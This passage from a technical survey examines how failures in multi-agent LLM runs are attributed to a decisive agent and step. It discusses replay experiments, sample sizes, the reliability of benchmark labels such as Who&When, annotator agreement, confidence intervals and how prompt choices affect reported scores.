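Luan and colleagues' best method shows that repairing symptoms can work. It looks for visible problems, such as an agent repeating an action that has already failed, then returns to that point and gives the agent tailored advice. One attempt per run rescued 20.2% of their 536 failed runs, compared with 3.7% when replaying from a random step and 1.3% from the last step. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the value of choosing the right step from the value of the advice, because the random and last-step replays included no advice based on symptoms.

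If repairing a step makes the run succeed, that step may be the decisive error. To confirm this, the developer has to check that the repair added no information the agent couldn't have had, and that correcting an earlier mistake wouldn't also have made the run succeed.

### How many replays are enough

Smaller effects take more replays to detect. If a correction raises the success rate from 15.4% to 37.8%, the usual sample-size formula gives nearly 60 replays with the correction and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the correction raises the rate to 80%, about ten of each should be enough.

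Canale and Soulis use five of each, which is too few to measure the effect of most corrections precisely, but averaging over 62 failed runs gives a much more reliable score for each judge. They use small models as agents to reduce computing, and estimate that replays with a frontier model would take 10 to 100 times as much.

Finding the decisive step when none is suspected takes many more replays. Shen and colleagues first ran eight continuations from every fifth or tenth step. Where the success rate dropped sharply, they tested the steps in between until they had narrowed the drop to neighbouring steps. They then increased the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop, and ran at least 16 on each side of the steps that LLM judges had blamed. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run in total. *TrajAudit* reports a price of nearly a dollar per coding run,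 so the cost could approach 300 dollars per failure, though continuations from late steps would be cheaper.

Relying on a judge alone is risky, because in those tests the agent's estimated chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps the judges chose. Using a judge to propose a few suspects and then testing them still takes far fewer replays than testing the whole run. With three suspects and ten replays of each kind per suspect, a developer would need 60 replays.

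Existing replays can't always serve as these controls. FAMAS's re-runs start from the beginning, so they don't measure the chance of recovery from a suspected step. Some of AgenTracer's corrected replays may have succeeded by luck.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also changes individual steps to estimate how much each contributed to a failure. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, CausalFlow re-executes the later steps where it can and otherwise predicts them. Prediction avoids a replay, but it leaves the developer with another untested claim about what would have happened.

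## How reliable the benchmark labels and comparisons are

Every accuracy figure for Who&When measures agreement with a human label. If the label is wrong, a method that finds the real cause is marked wrong, and a method that makes the same mistake as the annotators is marked correct.

### How three experts labelled Who&When

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts in AI agents each labelled a third of the 184 logs alone and marked the doubtful cases, which made up 15% to 30% of the total, depending on the expert. The three then discussed these cases until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked some of another's labels, and they relabelled any that didn't meet the shared standard. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, an average of about 27 minutes per log. That is short for a Magentic-One log with more than 100 steps, especially since annotators sometimes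 had to visit the websites to check whether the information was there.

The annotators imagined the effect of each correction from the log and didn't run the corrected system.

The definition of the decisive error is also ambiguous. Under this definition, once a mistake is corrected, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that the later agents make no mistakes either, correcting the first mistake always rescues the run, so the decisive error is the first mistake. If the later agents only react to the correction, one of them can still make the run fail.

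The annotators' written guideline differs from both readings. Under it, annotators choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. In the supermarket run, an annotator might decide that stating that no shop qualifies after a single empty search is a more serious mistake than writing a clumsy query. The annotator would then choose the answer writer at step 5, while the formula gives the query writer at step 2. The guideline also allows for some subjectivity and requires a choice even when no agent made an obvious mistake.

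### Reviewing the labels

Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who built DoVer, reviewed 29 of the hand-crafted logs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these 14 logs, the team made several attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the blame. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some logs had more than one of these problems.)

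In one log, the Orchestrator told the file-reading agent to open a PDF that WebSurfer may not have downloaded, and the agent got a "file not found" message. The label marks step 4, where the reviewers saw no obvious error. The run ended at step 23, when a content filter blocked a request to the language model. A content filter also ended at least five of the other uncertain runs. Correcting an earlier step might have avoided the block, but the log can't show whether it would have.

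GPT-4o found the labelled step in 44% of the 15 more certain cases and 24% of the 14 uncertain ones. GPT-5 found it in 53% and 7%, respectively. (One sentence in the appendix reverses this comparison.) This suggests that bad labels lower the scores, but the groups are very small. The reviewers also noticed the problem with the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so they may have judged labels more strictly in cases the models got wrong.

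*Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of the cases (about 39 logs) can't be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. This affects the labels as well as the judges, because the annotators had some extra information, such as the agents' prompts in the algorithm-generated subset, but not a full record of what each agent received. Some of their labels for these logs may therefore be guesses. The paper shows one such case, in which re-running the system to recover the missing inputs largely resolved the ambiguity, but it doesn't explain how the others were classified.

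### Two rules that blame different agents

Unlike Who&When, TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to do so.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step rescue the run? | Can the team still recover afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
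| 1 | Planner | Asks for the shops, their salad prices and a check of each price | There is no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | Researcher | Invents a price of 12 dollars for a salad that costs 17 | Yes | Yes, at step 3 |
| 3 | Verifier | Approves the prices without checking them | Yes | No |
| 4 | Answer writer | Includes the shop in the answer | Yes, trivially | No |

Who&When labels the researcher's mistake at step 2 as the cause, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would make the run succeed. TraceElephant labels the verifier's mistake at step 3, because that is where the team misses its last chance to recover. Without a verifier, both would label the researcher's mistake, so TraceElephant's label for the same invented price depends on which other agents are on the team.

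Either answer can be useful, since a developer may want to stop the researcher from inventing prices or make the verifier check them. But an answer that is correct under one rule is wrong under the other, so the judge's prompt should state which rule applies.

TraceElephant's formula is stricter than its explanation, because it requires every feasible continuation to fail. In the example, the answer writer might check the price even though that isn't its job. If this counts as feasible, failure becomes inevitable only at step 4. The annotators therefore have to decide which agents were responsible for catching the mistake.

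*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* runs code to check whether failed runs have a point of no return. In its tests, customer-service agents make changes to a database, and the point of no return is the earliest change after which the correct actions no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) had one. In the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. On airline tasks, the share of failures with a point of no return ranged from 0% to 35%, depending on the agent's model. On telecom tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, it reached 87% for GPT-4.1.

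When a benchmark labels the step where the agent gave up, as this one does, a method can score well by always naming the last step, without examining the failure. On three sets of tasks where agents mostly gave up, this method was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a verified point of no return, guessing from a step's position alone did little better than chance. In Who&When's hand-crafted logs, always naming the last step finds 12% of the labelled steps, more than the 8.8% GPT-4o found with the best single procedure in the original experiments.

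### How often experts agree

TraceElephant's annotators also resolved their disagreements through discussion, but first they measured them with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The first-round labels had an alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, so the step labels fall slightly short.

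An alpha of 0.64 means that two annotators chose different steps in about 34% of cases ($0.36\times0.95$), assuming that two random labels would name different steps 95% of the time and that all disagreements count equally. A judge as good as one of these experts would then agree with another expert about two thirds of the time. The best judge in the original TraceElephant experiments found 33.3% of the labelled steps, so disagreement about the labels probably explains only part of the judges' errors.

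In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that carry out long searches, only one person labelled each case, so the benchmark can't measure disagreement between annotators. An LLM first suggested where the error might be, so the labels may favour the kinds of error that LLMs notice. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had several people annotate some of the runs in *LongRCA Bench*. On 294 of these runs, they repeatedly drew one person's label for each run to test how much the scores of six methods depend on the choice of annotator.

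### The case for several valid answers

Annotators who discuss a failure can settle on a single label even when two answers are equally reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies these disagreements using MP-Bench, a new collection of 289 runs by Magentic-One and CaptainAgent teams. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total.

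All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%. Analysts may disagree, according to In and colleagues, because they expect different strategies. One may expect the agents to search the web first and object when an agent starts by writing code. Another may accept this approach and object only to a later step.

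These figures don't show how often the experts disagreed about the decisive error, because they could mark as many steps as they liked. If the three experts together marked an average of six steps per run and all agreed on one main error in every run, only about 17% of the marked steps would have unanimous support. Some of the disagreement may also come from one expert being stricter than the others.

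MP-Bench scores a ranked list instead of a single answer. It runs a judge three times and ranks the steps by how many of the runs flagged them. In the simpler of its two versions, the score of the ranking is proportional to

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_k\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)},$$

where $g_k$ is the number of experts who marked the step in position $k$. Dividing this by the highest possible value gives the normalized score, nDCG. Suppose three experts marked step A, two marked B and one marked C. A judge that ranks them B, A, C gets $2+1.89+0.5=4.39$, compared with 4.76 for the best order, so its nDCG is 0.92. If A were the only correct answer, ordinary accuracy would give the judge no credit for putting B first.

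Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an nDCG score of 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the shorter CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. These scores consider only the top five steps and give more weight to steps that more experts marked. In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks come from requiring a single answer, not from the limits of the models. Their results show that LLM judges find many of the steps that experts object to, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence because nDCG gives partial credit and is therefore naturally higher than exact accuracy. In and colleagues could test the claim by scoring the same answers with both metrics and comparing the judges with individual experts.

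*TRAIL* also allows several errors to be marked per run. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 81.1% of 143 *TRAIL* runs have errors marked in more than one place, with an average of about four places per run. If each run could have only one label, annotators would have to choose among them. Marking every error avoids this choice but doesn't show a developer which one to fix first.

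### What a few dozen logs can show

Even with perfect labels, Who&When would be too small for many of the comparisons that researchers make with it. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ logs, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval that works fairly well for small samples:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

The intervals below are calculated as if the logs were a random sample of similar failures. FAMAS is scored on clusters of similar actions rather than exact steps.

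| Method | Test logs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 184, both subsets | 29.3% | 23% to 36% |
| GPT-4o judge, step by step, with reference answer | 184, both subsets | 19.7% | 15% to 26% |
| EMFA | 58, hand-crafted | 32.8% | 22% to 46% |
| CHIEF | 58, hand-crafted | 29.3% | 19% to 42% |
| SOAP | 29, half of the hand-crafted logs | 34.5% | 20% to 53% |
| ErrorProbe with Qwen3.5-9B | 29, half of the hand-crafted logs | 21.8% | 11% to 40% |

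Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when two methods were tested on the same logs. In that case, the comparison depends only on the logs that exactly one method gets right. If the methods are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such a log right. The chance that the same method gets all six of six such logs right is $2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 3%, while for five out of five it is about 6%. A lead of fewer than six logs therefore can't be significant at the 5% level. Six logs correspond to 3.3 percentage points on the full benchmark, 10.3 on the hand-crafted subset and 20.7 on a test half of 29.

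EMFA leads CHIEF by two logs, which is far too few to be statistically significant. FAMAS leads the LLM judge by about 18 logs, which is significant unless the two methods rarely succeed on the same logs. On the hand-crafted logs, SOAP leads ErrorProbe by an average of fewer than four logs per test half.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues averaged SOAP's results over three random test halves, so the results are somewhat more reliable than the last two intervals suggest. But the halves overlap, so together they contain only about 51 different hand-crafted logs on average, not 87. The standard deviation between halves also doesn't measure all the uncertainty about new failures. On the algorithm-generated logs, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe SOAP's 7.9-point lead over ErrorProbe as about three standard deviations, but it amounts to about five logs in a single half of 63.

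Researchers could settle many of these comparisons by publishing each method's answer for each log. Larger benchmarks such as Who&When Pro also help, though the errors in Who&When Pro are artificial.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

A small change to the prompt can matter more than a new method. With the original all-at-once prompt, the judge has to give a step number, but the steps in the log aren't numbered. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, it gave a step number beyond the end of the log in 20.6% of the algorithm-generated cases and 13.8% of the hand-crafted ones. They then numbered the steps and later added the annotators' guideline. The judges in the table had the reference answer, but the results without it were similar.

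| All-at-once judge | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps and guideline | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and guideline | 45.8% | 23.6% |

Numbering the steps more than doubled step-level accuracy on both subsets, while agent-level accuracy changed by less than four points. GPT-4o had apparently often found the right step but miscounted its position. With numbered steps, it scores higher than the causal-graph method (36.2%) and MASPrism (36.5%) on the algorithm-generated logs. Many papers compare their methods with a judge that sees unnumbered steps, so part of their reported improvement may come from avoiding miscounting.

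Step numbering may also explain why all-at-once did better than step-by-step in the original TraceElephant experiments but not in later ones. TraceElephant's records include step numbers, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran their judges with the original Who&When code and removed the inputs that TraceElephant provides. The figures below are for GPT-4o with the reference answer.

| Procedure | Experiment | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: step |
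|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| All-at-once | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| Step-by-step | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Step-by-step | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 18.6% | 19.6% |

All-at-once does far worse in the second experiment, but step-by-step, which doesn't require counting steps, does almost as well as before. Missing inputs alone should have hurt both. TraceElephant also stores the step numbers among the input fields, so its own test without inputs may have removed the numbers too. If so, that test overstates how much the inputs help.

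Whether the judge receives the reference answer can matter just as much. With Qwen3.5-9B, providing the answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy on CORRECT-ERROR from 31.2% to 52.0%. The CORRECT-ERROR figures are unweighted averages over seven sets of tasks, so a set with 50 runs counts as much as one with 733.

Papers also test on different parts of Who&When. Some use all of it, some use a random half, and some use the 10% left over after training. Even the original experiments may not have used the same logs throughout. On the algorithm-generated subset, the step-by-step judge's scores of 25.51% and 15.31% correspond to 25 and 15 out of 98, the number of GAIA logs in the subset. No whole number out of the full 126 gives either percentage. On the hand-crafted subset, 8.77% is five out of 57, while 6.90% is four out of 58. Results for trained methods also depend on whether runs of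 the same task appear in both the training and test data. *ReCast* prevents this overlap on Who&When Pro by keeping all runs of a task together.

What counts as a step also varies. Who&When's Magentic-One logs average 51.6 steps but only 28.8 calls to a language model, because they split the Orchestrator's choice of the next agent into several entries. This makes it harder to find the right step than the right call. *SearchAuditor* labels a range of acceptable steps as well as a single critical one, so a score based on the range would be more lenient than exact accuracy.

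Re-running the competing methods under the same conditions would avoid most of these problems, but this isn't always possible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tried to rebuild ECHO, AgenTracer, FAMAS and another method called GraphTracer, for which it found no runnable code. It couldn't match the published results, so it left all four out of its comparison.
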